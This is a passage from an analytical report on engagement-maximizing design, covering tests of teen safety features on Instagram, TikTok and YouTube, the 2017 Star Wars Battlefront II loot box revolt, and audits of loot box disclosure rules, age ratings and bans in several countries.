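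Meta rejects this account and says it has introduced many features to help teenagers. Béjar is a committed critic and can't know the motives of everyone who worked on the reminder, but his point about defaults doesn't depend on them. He also said that when Zuckerberg makes something a priority, "mountains move in months", according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). Facebook's quick removal of viral videos in 2017 suggests he is right about that.

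### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In 2023 TikTok changed the default for every user under 18, so that after 60 minutes a day the feed stopped unless they entered a passcode. The change had almost no effect in TikTok's own test, where daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4%, according to *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024).

These figures became public because Kentucky's attorney general, who sued TikTok in October 2024, redacted the confidential passages so poorly that reporters could copy and paste the hidden text. That text included a project manager's remark that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent". The first of TikTok's three measures of success for the prompt was improving public trust through media coverage. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the complaint also alleges TikTok planned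 to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

The limit tool that Allcott and colleagues gave to adult volunteers cut their social media use by 16%. A tool that worked equally well on TikTok's teenagers would have exceeded the 10% drop at which the company planned to reconsider it. TikTok said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. Context could soften the project manager's remark, which may have been about one project among many, but it seems less likely to change the test result.

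### Tests of Teen Accounts

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and moved teenagers into them automatically. The accounts are private, limit who can send messages, mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and show a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes. Anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Meta announced the accounts shortly before a House committee took up the child safety bill, which Meta had lobbied against.

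Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, tested the protections in 2025, using accounts set up to look like those of teenagers, parents and strangers. They tested 47 of the 53 safety features listed on Meta's website. They rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available and 9 as useful but limited, and found that 8 worked as Meta had described. Most of these features concern strangers and harmful content. Seven concern time spent, and five of those failed. Muting notifications at night generally worked, but the testers could not trigger the promised late-night nudges. A teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to go through 50 switches on 10 screens.

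Fairplay also says that Take a Break appeared to have been withdrawn, because the testers found no sign of it between March and July 2025. A year later, Mosseri testified that it had been on by default for teenagers since late 2024. He may have been counting the 60-minute notification as a redesigned version of the feature, but if so, parents would have struggled to tell that from Meta's list.

A larger set of tests in 2026 covered 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University judged that 51 had failed, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. New York Times reporters repeated many of the tests and got the same results. The Star reported in *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026) that a teenager who reached a 60-minute limit on short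 videos on YouTube immediately got a button to ignore it for the day. YouTube replied that parents can set a limit that children can't bypass.

According to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, Meta said that the researchers had misrepresented its features or given no evidence that they were broken, and that teenagers with Teen Accounts see less sensitive content and spend less time on Instagram at night. The two sides disagree partly because the researchers counted a working feature as a failure if they thought a child was unlikely to find it. That is reasonable for judging protection, but it makes the total sound more like a count of bugs than it is. Meta may well be right about use at night, since the muted notifications passed the tests, but outsiders would need its data to check. A feature can also pass every test of this kind without changing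 anything, as TikTok's prompt did.

### What selected documents can prove

Internal documents are best at showing what a company measured and why it rejected a change. Stepanov wrote her memo to inform colleagues, not to win a lawsuit, and TikTok's analysts had no reason to understate the effect of their own prompt. Such documents can show that a company knew of a gentler design and rejected it to protect engagement. They are weaker evidence of how often this happened, because lawyers choose the most damaging pages from an enormous number and have no use for a memo about a change that a company approved without dispute. Facebook did make changes in 2017 that reduced use by 50 million hours a day. Mosseri complained in court about people "taking small bits from much larger documents", which was a reasonable objection, although Meta could have published more of them.

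Court filings can also overstate what a company document shows. TikTok's researchers estimated that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers noted that a video can be as short as 8 seconds, multiplied the two numbers and concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. With 30-second videos, the same calculation gives more than two hours. The larger problem is that the lawyers treated a habit as an addiction, which the 260-video estimate doesn't support.

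Exposure also affects what companies write down. Instagram employees discussed advice from Meta's lawyers to limit the data in a presentation to Mosseri to reduce his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he hadn't known about this. Volichenko testified that colleagues told him his well-being team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits. If staff have become more careful about what they write since 2021, a shortage of damaging recent documents would be poor evidence that the products have improved.

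### The feed itself

Regulators have had more success than critics in changing defaults, but they have also struggled to change the feed. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the children's rights group 5Rights counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat made between 2017 and 2024 because of law and regulation. Many were new defaults, such as private accounts for teenagers. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), tools such as parental controls were the largest group of changes at these companies from 2024 to 2026. A count treats minor settings and major redesigns alike, but the companies have shifted away from changes that would count as corrections.

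In March 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, publicly asked the platforms to make children's feeds safer. TikTok and YouTube offered no significant changes and said their feeds were already safe, according to Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). Meta offered to extend Instagram's content settings to Facebook. Ofcom's request concerned harmful posts rather than endless scrolling, so even full agreement might have left the feeds just as hard to stop using. Meta's settlement that August went further than any of its earlier changes for teenagers, but it did not address infinite scroll (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

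Companies may be leaving the feed alone partly because people like it. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), Larry Magid, a safety campaigner who sits on Meta's advisory councils, says he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. He would prefer gentler recommendations that draw more on the friends and interests a person has chosen. But the order of the posts bored him, and a platform could keep its recommendations and still give the feed an end.

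## The 2017 revolt against loot boxes in Star Wars Battlefront II

In November 2017 Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest American game publishers, stopped selling loot boxes in Star Wars Battlefront II a few hours before the game's release. Players had complained for weeks, and no law or court had ordered EA to stop. This is probably the clearest case of customers forcing a company to remove an engagement-maximizing design.

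### Credits, crystals and crates

Star Wars Battlefront II is an online shooting game that cost $60. Players fight in teams as soldiers, pilots or film characters such as Darth Vader. They earned credits by playing and could buy crystals with real money. They could spend either currency on loot crates, which held random Star Cards that gave a character better weapons or faster healing. Rock Paper Shotgun's *How loot crates and unlocks really work in Star Wars Battlefront 2* (2017) lists the price of an infantry crate as 4,000 credits or 200 crystals (about $2). A $100 pack of crystals was enough for 60 of these crates, each with one to three cards. The game had 324 cards, and many of the cards in the crates would be duplicates.

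Players could unlock Darth Vader only with credits, according to GameRevolution's *Here’s How Long it Takes to Unlock All Heroes*, although people often say that EA put him in a loot box. Money still helped, because players could buy loot boxes with purchased crystals and save their credits for Vader. Some loot boxes also contained credits.

Vader originally cost 60,000 credits. A Reddit user called TheHotterPotato worked out how long that would take, and Mein-MMO's *40 Stunden, um Darth Vader in Star Wars Battlefront 2 zu spielen?* published the figures. The average match lasted about 11 minutes and paid 275 credits, and the user put the average rate at 25.04 credits a minute:

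60,000 ÷ 25.04 = 2,396 minutes, or about 40 hours

At the same rate, an infantry crate took 2 hours and 40 minutes to earn. Players could also buy one for about $2, so EA was in effect charging them about 75 cents for each hour of play they skipped.

The 40-hour estimate may have been too high because it counted only the credits awarded for matches. Rock Paper Shotgun's writer earned about 3,000 credits in half a dozen matches, nearly twice TheHotterPotato's rate. At that rate, unlocking Vader would have taken about 22 hours. TechSpot's *You won't believe how much money or time it will take* reported another player's estimate that unlocking everything would take 4,528 hours or $2,100. Few players would want everything, but even 22 hours was a long time to spend unlocking one character in a game they had already paid for.

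### From the beta to the redesign

Players discovered the system in an open beta in October. They objected that people who paid would have an unfair advantage, and EA made some changes. The anger returned in November, when subscribers to EA's service got early access and saw how much it took to unlock heroes. On November 12, a buyer complained on Reddit about paying $80 and finding Vader locked. EA replied that it wanted players to feel "a sense of pride and accomplishment" from unlocking heroes. The reply drew 683,000 downvotes, a Guinness World Record, according to The Daily Dot. According to PC Gamer's *EA's infamous defense of Battlefront 2's awful grind*, the next most unpopular comment in Reddit's history was more than 600,000 votes behind.

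EA cut the price of Vader and other leading heroes by 75%, so earning Vader now took about 10 hours at TheHotterPotato's rate. Trusted Reviews reported that EA also cut the reward for finishing the single-player story from 20,000 credits to 5,000. The reward still covered a third of Vader's price, and the remainder fell from 40,000 credits to 10,000. The price cut was therefore a real concession, though the reward cut looked like a trick and the crates stayed on sale.

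On November 15 Belgium's gambling regulator opened an investigation into the game. The next day EA's chief executive, Andrew Wilson, spoke by phone with an executive at Disney, which owns Star Wars and had licensed it to EA. A few hours later EA turned off all purchases in the game, which went on general sale on November 17. GamesBeat's *Star Wars: Battlefront II microtransactions go offline until EA can ‘make changes’* first identified the executive on the call as Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive, then corrected this to Jimmy Pitaro, who ran Disney's consumer products and games division. The Wall Street Journal's *EA Halts In-Game Sales for 'Star Wars Battlefront' Sequel* (2017) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that Iger was alarmed and that Pitaro had sent EA a message outlining Disney's concerns.

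EA apologized but said that purchases would return once it had changed the game. It announced the changes in March 2018, in *Revamped Progression is Coming Soon*. Players could now get Star Cards only by playing, and EA no longer sold crates. From April they could buy costumes directly, with credits or crystals. On the five-step scale, ending crate sales counts as a removed feature, and EA had not put the crates back on sale by the time it stopped adding content in 2020. But it still gave players free crates for logging in each day, with random costumes, poses or credits inside, so the game kept an unpredictable reward for coming back.

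### What the revolt cost EA

Many headlines said the revolt had cut EA's market value by $3 billion. The shares stood at $119.60 on October 31. GameSpot's *EA Stock Price Drops After Star Wars Battlefront 2 Microtransaction Removal* (2017) reported that they fell 2.5% on release day, to $108.82. By November 28 they had lost 8.5% over the month, which is where the $3 billion figure comes from (Meyer, 2017, *Here’s Why EA’s ‘Star Wars Battlefront II’ Debacle Has Spooked Investors*). Wccftech's *Star Wars Battlefront II Stalls EA’s Good Year* (2017) put the fall at 12%, with the shares at $105.55.

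The revolt probably caused much of this, since shares in EA's rivals rose over the same month. But even at $105.55, EA's shares were up around 35% for the year. At the end of January 2018 they were above their price before the revolt, reaching $123.53 in after-hours trading, according to GamesBeat's *EA is weathering Star Wars: Battlefront II selling only 9 million copies*.

Sales also fell short of the forecast, though reports disagree on the numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported 9 million copies against an expected 10 million. According to MP1st (2018), the Journal's reporter later said that EA had given her the wrong figure and had said 7 million on its call with investors. EA (2018) said on that call that it had expected to sell about 8 million and had missed by less than a million. Either way, sales were roughly a tenth below the forecast.

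British sales look much worse. MCV's *EA share dip wipes $3 billion from publisher’s value* (2017) reports that first-week sales of boxed copies were 61% lower than for the 2015 Battlefront. Some buyers had switched to downloads, which EA said had grown from 16% to 28% of the series' console sales. If British buyers followed the same pattern, total first-week sales still fell by about 55%. But the 2015 game came out just before the first Star Wars film in ten years, and EA had never expected the sequel to match its sales, so the shortfall against EA's forecast is a better measure of the revolt's effect.

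The damage to EA as a whole was small. Its net bookings, roughly what customers spent in the quarter, were $1.97 billion, only $29 million below its guidance. Spending on live services, which include in-game purchases, rose 39% to a third-quarter record. EA attributed the increase to The Sims 4 and Ultimate Team, a sports-game mode built around loot boxes.

### Why it worked

Battlefront II's crates were unusually easy to attack. Anyone could calculate how many matches it would take to unlock Darth Vader, whereas nobody can identify the point at which scrolling through a social media feed becomes excessive. The crates also hurt players who never bought one, because they would have to fight opponents who had. A company that depends on a few big spenders can usually risk annoying its other users, but EA also needed the other players to pay $60 for the game.

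Reddit gave these people a place to organize, and newspapers could report the number of downvotes. Some players also canceled their orders, so EA faced lost sales as well as complaints. In the short run, EA had less to lose by giving in than by holding out, because most of the holiday sales were still to come and it had earned almost nothing from the crates so far. It told the US securities regulator that turning off purchases would not materially affect its results for the year. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Wall Street Journal thought the move made EA less likely to miss its sales target.

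Disney had more leverage than any player because it owned the characters. It also had a new Star Wars film opening in December, and a scandal about charging children for Darth Vader could hurt it far more than its share of crate sales could help. Social media users rarely have a company with that much leverage on their side.

The threat of legal action may also have mattered. Morris (2018), in *Electronic Arts Will Not Sell 'Loot Crates' in Star Wars*, suggested that lawmakers may have influenced the redesign as much as consumers did, since Belgian authorities were considering whether to treat loot crates as gambling and a Hawaii legislator wanted to ban them. EA cut the hero prices before the Belgian investigation began, so players deserve most of the credit for that change. It turned off purchases a day after the investigation began and within hours of the call with Disney, and nobody outside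 the company can say how much each of these influenced the decision. But EA kept selling loot boxes in its soccer series FIFA, where it had at least as much reason to worry about gambling law, which suggests that the law was not its main concern.

One episode can't show which of these conditions were necessary, but a comparison with FIFA helps narrow them down. In FIFA's Ultimate Team mode, gamers build a squad from random packs of soccer players, and squads with better soccer players win more matches.

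| | Battlefront II | FIFA Ultimate Team |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the game | Full price | Full price |
| What the packs held | Random items, some giving an advantage | Random players, some giving an advantage |
| History | New to the series | In the series since 2009 |
| EA's income from it before the revolt | Almost none | About $650 million a year |
| Pressure from the brand's owner | Disney objected | No comparable public intervention |

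Selling random advantages in a full-price game was therefore not enough to make EA give in. Morris (2017), in *Will Electronic Arts’ Waffling Torpedo Star Wars Battlefront’s Revenue?*, cites the gaming site Eurogamer's explanation that FIFA's players are older and more casual. They had also had eight years to get used to the packs. Even if they had revolted, EA would have had far more to lose by giving in to their demands.

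### What stayed on sale

Ultimate Team brought in $775 million in the year to March 2017, according to Game World Observer (2021). It made $1.18 billion the next year, when the revolt took place, and $1.62 billion in the year to March 2021. By then it provided 29% of EA's revenue, GamesIndustry.biz reported. EA (2026) still named Ultimate Team in February 2026 as a reason for the growth of its soccer series, now called EA Sports FC. Random packs are central to the mode, but not all of its revenue comes from them.

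The revolt made companies more careful with full-price games. Within days, EA reworked the upgrade system in its racing game Need for Speed Payback, according to Taylor's *EA share price dips following loot box debacle*. In 2018, Warner Bros. stopped selling loot boxes in Middle-earth: Shadow of War. But most of the players' anger was about unfairness, and a company could appease them by selling random items that gave no advantage. EA did this in Apex Legends, a free shooting game it launched in 2019 with random packs of costumes and decorations. On the day Battlefront II came out, the industry analyst Daniel Ahmad had predicted that loot boxes would stay and that EA would make them "fun and addictive" instead of "intrusive and predatory", according to GameSpot's *Shortly Before Star Wars: Battlefront 2's Release, EA Removes Microtransactions For Now*.

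Loot boxes remained common across the industry after the revolt. The games researcher David Zendle and colleagues studied the most-played games on Steam, the largest store for PC games, from 2010 to 2019. By April 2019, 17 months after the revolt, 71% of the players in their sample were playing games with loot boxes. Most of the growth had come between 2012 and 2014. The share of players in games that sold a competitive advantage had leveled off at about 17% by late 2015, so the revolt can't explain why those games stopped spreading.

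The revolt had even less effect on phones, where most games are free and rely on in-game purchases. Zendle and colleagues found loot boxes in 59% of the 100 top-earning iPhone games in early 2019. A separate count in 2021 found them in 77% of Britain's top 100. The two teams used different methods, so the true increase may have been smaller, but there is no sign of a decline.

### From loot boxes to battle passes

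Some large games replaced loot boxes, often with a battle pass. Players pay around $10 at the start of a season of about ten weeks, then unlock a published list of rewards by playing. Fortnite, a free shooting game, made the format popular from December 2017. The switch may not have been a response to the revolt, despite the timing. Dota 2 had sold an early battle pass in 2013, and Fortnite's success gave other companies a good reason to copy the format regardless of the backlash.

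A battle pass removes chance, since buyers can see every reward before they pay. It also limits what someone can spend on the pass itself, which matters most for the heaviest spenders. But it adds a deadline. If a pass has 100 levels and the season lasts 70 days, a player who wants every reward must clear about 1.4 levels a day. If she takes a week off, she must clear about 1.6 a day for the rest of the season. If she falls behind, she loses rewards she thinks of as already paid for, unless the game sells her the missing levels. The pass may therefore pressure her less to spend than a loot box would, but it pressures her more to keep playing.

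Many games with battle passes also sell costumes directly. A direct sale is more honest than a loot box because the buyer knows the price of what she wants, but that price can be high. The shooting game Overwatch replaced paid loot boxes with a battle pass and a shop in 2022, and some costumes in the shop cost about $20. Players used to earning costumes from free boxes complained that they now got much less without paying. In 2025 the developer, Blizzard, brought loot boxes back as a reward for playing.

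## Audits of loot box disclosures and bans

Most of the top-earning phone games still had loot boxes after the revolt. China had begun to regulate them earlier in 2017, and other governments, app stores and trade bodies followed. The table lists the main rules and the step each would reach on the five-step scale if every company complied.

| Rule | In force from | What companies must do | Step if obeyed |
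|---|---|---|---|
| China's disclosure law | 2017 | Publish the odds | Disclosure |
| Apple's App Store rule | 2017 | Publish the odds | Disclosure |
| Belgium's reading of its gambling law | 2018 | Stop selling loot boxes | Feature removed |
| South Korea's disclosure law | March 2024 | Publish the odds of each item | Disclosure |
| UK industry principles | July 2024 | Publish the odds, and get a parent's consent for under-18s | Disclosure for adults, changed default for minors |
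| Australia's age ratings | September 2024 | Carry a rating of at least M (not recommended under 15) | Disclosure |
| Brazil's child safety law | March 2026 | Stop selling loot boxes to under-18s | Feature removed for minors |
| Europe's PEGI age ratings | June 2026 | Carry a 16 rating by default | Disclosure |

Five of these rules require companies only to disclose information, so even full compliance would not count as a correction, and many companies don't comply. Unenforced rules need a different remedy from rules that do little good even when companies follow them, and an audit can detect only noncompliance.

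### How an audit works

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar at City University of Hong Kong, has led most of this research. He and his colleagues start with a list of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country on a particular day. They download each game, play it for up to an hour and try to reach everything on sale. They take a screenshot of each paid loot box they find. Then they look for whatever the rule requires, such as published odds. The compliance rate is the share of games selling loot boxes that follow the rule.

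An hour is too short to find every loot box, so the counts of games that sell them are minimums. Compliance is probably worse among less popular games, because earlier audits had already pushed some of the biggest ones to fix their disclosures. Xiao campaigns for stricter rules and has filed complaints against companies. But he and his colleagues usually publish their standards before an audit and share the evidence afterwards, so a company that disagrees can point to any disclosure they missed.

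The audits also can't show whether the published odds are true. South Korea's consumer regulator fined the games company Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million) in January 2024 for deliberately publishing false odds in its game MapleStory. The regulator relied on internal company documents, and the game could have passed an audit.

### What published odds mean

Suppose a game states that each box has a 0.6% chance of containing the item a player wants. If the boxes are independent of each other, then

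average number of boxes needed = 1 ÷ 0.006 ≈ 167

chance of still not having the item after *n* boxes = 0.994ⁿ

If each box has a 0.6% chance of containing the item, about 55% of buyers still won't have it after 100 boxes (0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Someone who multiplied 0.6% by 100 would expect a 60% chance of getting it by then, but the real chance is 45%. At $2 a box, the average cost of getting the item is about $333, but one buyer in 20 still won't have it after spending $1,000.

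Many games have a ceiling, also called a pity mechanic, which guarantees the item after a set number of purchases. A guarantee on the 90th box lowers the average number of boxes needed from 167 to 70. About 59% of buyers would still have to pay for all 90. The ceiling limits the worst losses, but it also gives someone who has opened 80 boxes a strong reason to buy ten more.

The 0.6% may also be the chance of getting any item in a whole category. If a "legendary" category contains ten equally likely items, the chance of getting a particular one is 0.06%, and a player needs 1,667 boxes on average to get it. South Korean law therefore requires odds for each item and details of any ceiling.

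### Disclosure in five audits

Apple has required games in its store to publish loot box odds since December 2017, a month after the revolt. All the audits below covered iPhone games, which were subject to this rule. Xiao and Park (2025), *Better than industry self-regulation*, audited games in South Korea and compared the results with those from China, the Netherlands and Britain. The first British figures come from an earlier audit, *What are the odds?*, and the second from Xiao and Lund (2025), *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*.

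| Country and date | Rule on odds, besides Apple's | Games with loot boxes, out of 100 | Share of those that published odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, mid-2020 | Disclosure law | 91 | 95.6% |
| UK, mid-2021 | None specific to loot boxes | 77 | 64.0% |
| South Korea, spring 2024 | Disclosure law, newly in force | 90 | 84.4% |
| Netherlands, mid-2024 | General consumer law, not enforced | 86 | 34.9% |
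| UK, second half of 2024 | Industry principles | 81 | 63.0% |

The audits used slightly different methods. In South Korea, for example, the researchers checked only the first loot box they found in each game, while in Britain in 2024 they counted a game if it published odds for at least one loot box. But the gaps between countries are too large for these differences to explain.

Xiao and Park conclude that law works better than self-regulation, but the Dutch result suggests that enforcement matters more than whether a rule is law. Dutch and EU consumer authorities hold that existing law already requires companies to publish odds, yet about two-thirds of the Dutch games with loot boxes didn't. This is partly because 24 of the top 100 Dutch games were casino-style games, but even without them, only 48.4% of the games with loot boxes published odds. Taiwan has required odds by law since 2023,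 and Huang, Xiao and Xiong (2026), in *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations*, found that many companies there ignored the requirement too. China has unusual leverage over companies because a game needs the government's approval before going on sale.

South Korea tried self-regulation before it passed a disclosure law. From 2017, an industry body tried to embarrass game makers by publishing a monthly list of games that hid their odds. The American game Dota 2 stayed on the list for more than five years. After the law took effect, the country's game-rating body began checking popular games regularly and following up on players' complaints. In the first 100 days, it looked into 1,255 cases and asked for 266 corrections, of which companies made 185.

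The rules were harder to enforce against foreign companies. The government issued formal orders in five of the outstanding cases, all against foreign companies, and by July 2024 none had obeyed. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is about $14,500, which is trivial for the publisher of a successful game. The rating body planned instead to ask Apple and Google to remove the games from their South Korean stores, a much more serious threat.

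The compliance rates also overstate how well the companies informed players, because the researchers accepted almost any disclosure a player could find. One South Korean game passed by sending players to an outside web forum that required them to verify their identity. Only 31 of the 90 games with loot boxes showed the odds automatically or behind a button that mentioned probability. In Britain in 2021, only 5 of 75 did.

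### The British industry's principles

In July 2022 the British government decided not to legislate on loot boxes and asked the industry to improve its own protections, warning that it would consider a law if they did not improve. A year later Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles and gave companies until July 2024 to adopt them. Xiao and Lund checked the three principles that an outsider could test, once before the deadline and once after.

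| Principle | January 2024 sample | July 2024 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Get a parent's consent before an under-18 buys a loot box | Not yet due | 0% |
| State in the app store that the game has loot boxes | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Publish odds for every loot box | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The 8.6% is the share of games that disclosed odds for every loot box found in an hour, a stricter standard than the one used in 2021. The share of games in Britain that disclosed odds for at least one loot box barely changed in three years, from 64% to 63%. The principles therefore seem to have added almost nothing to Apple's existing rule.

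The 0% compliance rate for parental consent depends on how ten games with loot boxes are counted. The researchers told each game that they were 17, and these ten did not allow players of that age. Counting them all as compliant would raise the rate to 12.5%, but most were easy to get into anyway. Coin Master, for example, asked players to confirm that they were adults, and the only button on the screen was "confirm".

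Ukie objected in advance that the study ignored the parental controls built into phones. The objection is serious because a parent who turns on Apple's controls can approve or refuse every purchase a child makes. Xiao and Lund reply that the parent usually sees only a request to buy a game currency and isn't told when the child spends it on loot boxes. They also point out that these controls existed before the principles, so the principles must have been meant to add something. Their test probably understates how well children with careful parents are protected, but it is a fair test of what the games themselves had changed.

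In June 2024 the researchers sent Ukie and the government a list of the games that broke the rules on labels and odds, with evidence. Of the 72 games that had not mentioned their loot boxes in the app store and still sold them, 11 added a notice, but none of the 70 games that had not published all their odds went on to do so. No game that had broken either rule was following both when the researchers checked again, and Apple had removed none of them. Adding a notice takes a few minutes, so the expense does not justify leaving it out. Only two games followed both rules throughout, and their makers, EA and Hutch Games, had helped to design the principles. Britain's advertising regulator had also censured both companies for failing to mention loot boxes, so outside enforcement contributed to their compliance.

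The government's own research later supported the same conclusion. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), an announcement by the department responsible for the games industry, reports a survey of nearly 2,500 children and more than 2,300 parents, in which 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes and a third of the parents lacked even a basic understanding of them. Some of those children will have had permission, so the 45% doesn't measure how often the protections failed, though parents who don't understand loot boxes can't give informed consent.

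In December 2026, more than four years after the government first warned that it might legislate if progress lagged, ministers and Ukie agreed a plan for better age checks, clearer information and regular reporting. According to Tupikova (2026), in *UK Loot Box Plan*, the industry's plan is due in late January 2027, and the government will still consider legislation if progress lags.

### Labels and age ratings

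Age-rating bodies in Europe and North America have a label for games that sell random items. One of Xiao's audits found that 71% of popular games with loot boxes lacked this label on Google's app store. The rating bodies corrected some games after he reported them, so they could act on complaints but weren't finding the errors themselves. Compliance was worse in advertising, where research cited by Xiao and Park found that 93% of British social media ads for games with loot boxes broke the rules on disclosing them.

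Until 2026, the European loot box label had no effect on a game's age rating. Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update* explains that a game rated suitable for 12-year-olds could contain a working loot box system. PEGI, which rates games in most of Europe, now gives games with paid random items a 16 rating by default and sometimes an 18. A similar change in Germany in 2023 raised the ratings of about one in three affected games, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026).

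The new rating covers only games submitted from June 2026 onward, according to GamesMarket's *Lootboxes now automatically PEGI 16 in changes inspired by Germany*. This leaves a large gap, because players spend most of their money on older games. Of the 83 games with loot boxes on the British top-100 list in January 2024, 66 were still on it six months later. A rule for new games could take years to reach most of the games children play, however well PEGI enforces it. Xiao has called for the rating to cover existing games too.

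Australia's rule has a similar gap, though it covers an older game once the company adds or changes a loot box. Hardwick, Egliston, Xiao and colleagues audited the 100 top-grossing mobile games there a year after the rule took effect and found widespread non-compliance. The maximum penalty for a wrong rating is about $6,000, according to *Loot boxes are still rife in kids' mobile games*, an article about their work republished in Pearls and Irritations. Many of these games earn millions, so a company might choose to break the rule and pay the penalty even if it expected to be caught every time.

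### Belgium's ban

Countries disagree about whether loot boxes are gambling mainly because they define gambling differently. In Britain, a game of chance counts as gambling only if the prize is money or worth money. Belgian law covers any game of chance in which a stake can lead to a gain or loss of any kind. In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal without a license, which no game company could get, and threatened to prosecute.

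MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* lists Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix among the large companies that complied with the ban. EA did so by ending Belgian sales of the currency that players used to buy FIFA packs. It had kept selling that currency everywhere during the revolt. The law therefore led EA to make a correction that pressure from its customers had not, though only in one small country.

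In *Breaking Ban*, Xiao found in mid-2022 that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold loot boxes despite the country's ban. The share was about the same in Britain, which had no ban, so the Belgian rule had made no visible difference among the highest-grossing phone games. Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings.

The regulator had the staff and budget to supervise casinos and betting shops, but not thousands of games from companies abroad. In a December 2024 report, it admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that a ban was not desirable, according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a list of official responses to Xiao's research. A month later, a court in Antwerp confirmed that paid loot boxes were illegal, in a case that a player had brought against Apple. Suing Apple was promising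 because it controls the only official iPhone app store in Belgium and could remove every offending game from it at once. The Antwerp court referred questions to the EU's highest court, but the two sides settled and the EU court never answered them.

Xiao advises other countries against a blanket ban. He argues that an unenforced ban gives parents a false sense of security and lets companies that break the law take business from those that obey it. Enforcement would address both problems, but his other objections would apply even if Belgium enforced its law well. Dedicated players can easily get around the technical blocks, and they are likely to include the heaviest spenders, who supply much of the revenue and may need the most protection. Companies may also withdraw a game, as the makers of Diablo Immortal did in Belgium and the Netherlands, so that even people who would never have bought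 a loot box can't play it.

These objections are reasonable, but the Belgian audit can't show how serious they are, because the regulator threatened companies and then did nothing. Nobody has yet measured how many players would get around an enforced ban, or how much they would spend.

### Courts in other countries

The Dutch gambling regulator threatened EA with penalties of up to €10 million over the packs in FIFA, and a lower court sided with the regulator. In March 2022 the country's highest administrative court overturned the decision because it regarded the packs as part of a larger game of skill rather than a separate game of chance. The regulator had enforced the rule, but the court found that it did not cover the packs.

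Austrian courts have moved in the same direction. A lower court ruled against Sony over FIFA packs, a decision that Simmons & Simmons' *New loot box gambling regulations 2023* contrasted with the Dutch ruling. But Carcasole reports in *Brazil’s President Signs Ban On Loot Boxes Aimed at U-18s Into Law* that Austria's Supreme Court has since held that the packs in EA Sports FC, FIFA's successor, are not gambling.

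The United States has no federal loot box law, and the FTC has relied on its general powers against deception. In January 2025 it announced a $20 million settlement with the publisher of Genshin Impact, a popular free game. The agency alleged that the company had misled players about their chances of winning rare prizes, hidden the cost by using several layers of game currency, and illegally collected children's data. The company disputed many of the allegations but agreed to publish its odds and exchange rates, let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and stop selling them to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent.

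The settlement goes further than most disclosure laws, but it binds only one company. Insider Gaming reports that private plaintiffs have since brought a class action accusing Valve of running an illegal gambling operation. If they win, the effect could be much wider, because players can resell many items from Valve's loot boxes for money, which makes the boxes look more like gambling under the narrower legal definitions.

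### Whether disclosure changes spending

China's high compliance rate makes it a good place to test whether published odds help. In a survey of Chinese players cited by Xiao and Park, most of those who had seen the odds said their spending didn't change. About 20% said they spent less, and about 10% said they spent more.

These figures are self-reported and show the number of players, not the amount of money. If the 10% included several very heavy spenders, total spending could have risen. Some players may have spent more because the odds were better than they had feared, or because they learned they were close to a guaranteed prize. No government tested disclosure in an experiment before requiring it, and none has measured its effect on actual spending since. A company could easily measure that effect by showing the odds prominently to a random half of its players.

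Publishing the odds is still worthwhile because people should be able to find out what they are buying, and false odds are easier to punish once a company has stated them. But the survey suggests that even if better enforcement achieved full compliance with the British, South Korean or Apple rule, most spending would stay the same.

### The link with problem gambling

In several parts of the world, researchers have found that both adults and teenagers who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more symptoms of problem gambling. The association is well established, but its cause is uncertain. Loot boxes might teach people to gamble, or people who already have gambling problems might be especially drawn to them. A trait such as impulsiveness could also lead people both to buy loot boxes and to gamble.

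Studies that follow people over time can rule out some explanations for the link between loot boxes and gambling. Xiao and Park cite several in which young people who bought loot boxes were more likely to gamble six months later, and spent more when they did. Because the loot box purchases came first, it is less likely that a gambling habit led to them. But an impulsive 17-year-old may buy loot boxes because the law keeps her out of casinos, and start gambling when she turns 18 whether or not she ever opened one. The British government concluded in 2022 that loot boxes were associated with gambling-related harm but that a causal relationship had not been established, and its 2026 announcement still describes the evidence that way.

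The industry correctly says that nobody has shown that loot boxes create problem gamblers, and it uses this uncertainty to argue against strict rules. But the harm doesn't depend entirely on whether they do. If people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes, companies are earning money from customers who struggle to stop, and a spending limit could help those customers even if loot boxes didn't cause their problem. If loot boxes lead young people into gambling, keeping minors away from them matters more. The evidence therefore supports some protection more strongly than it supports any particular rule.

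### Bans for minors

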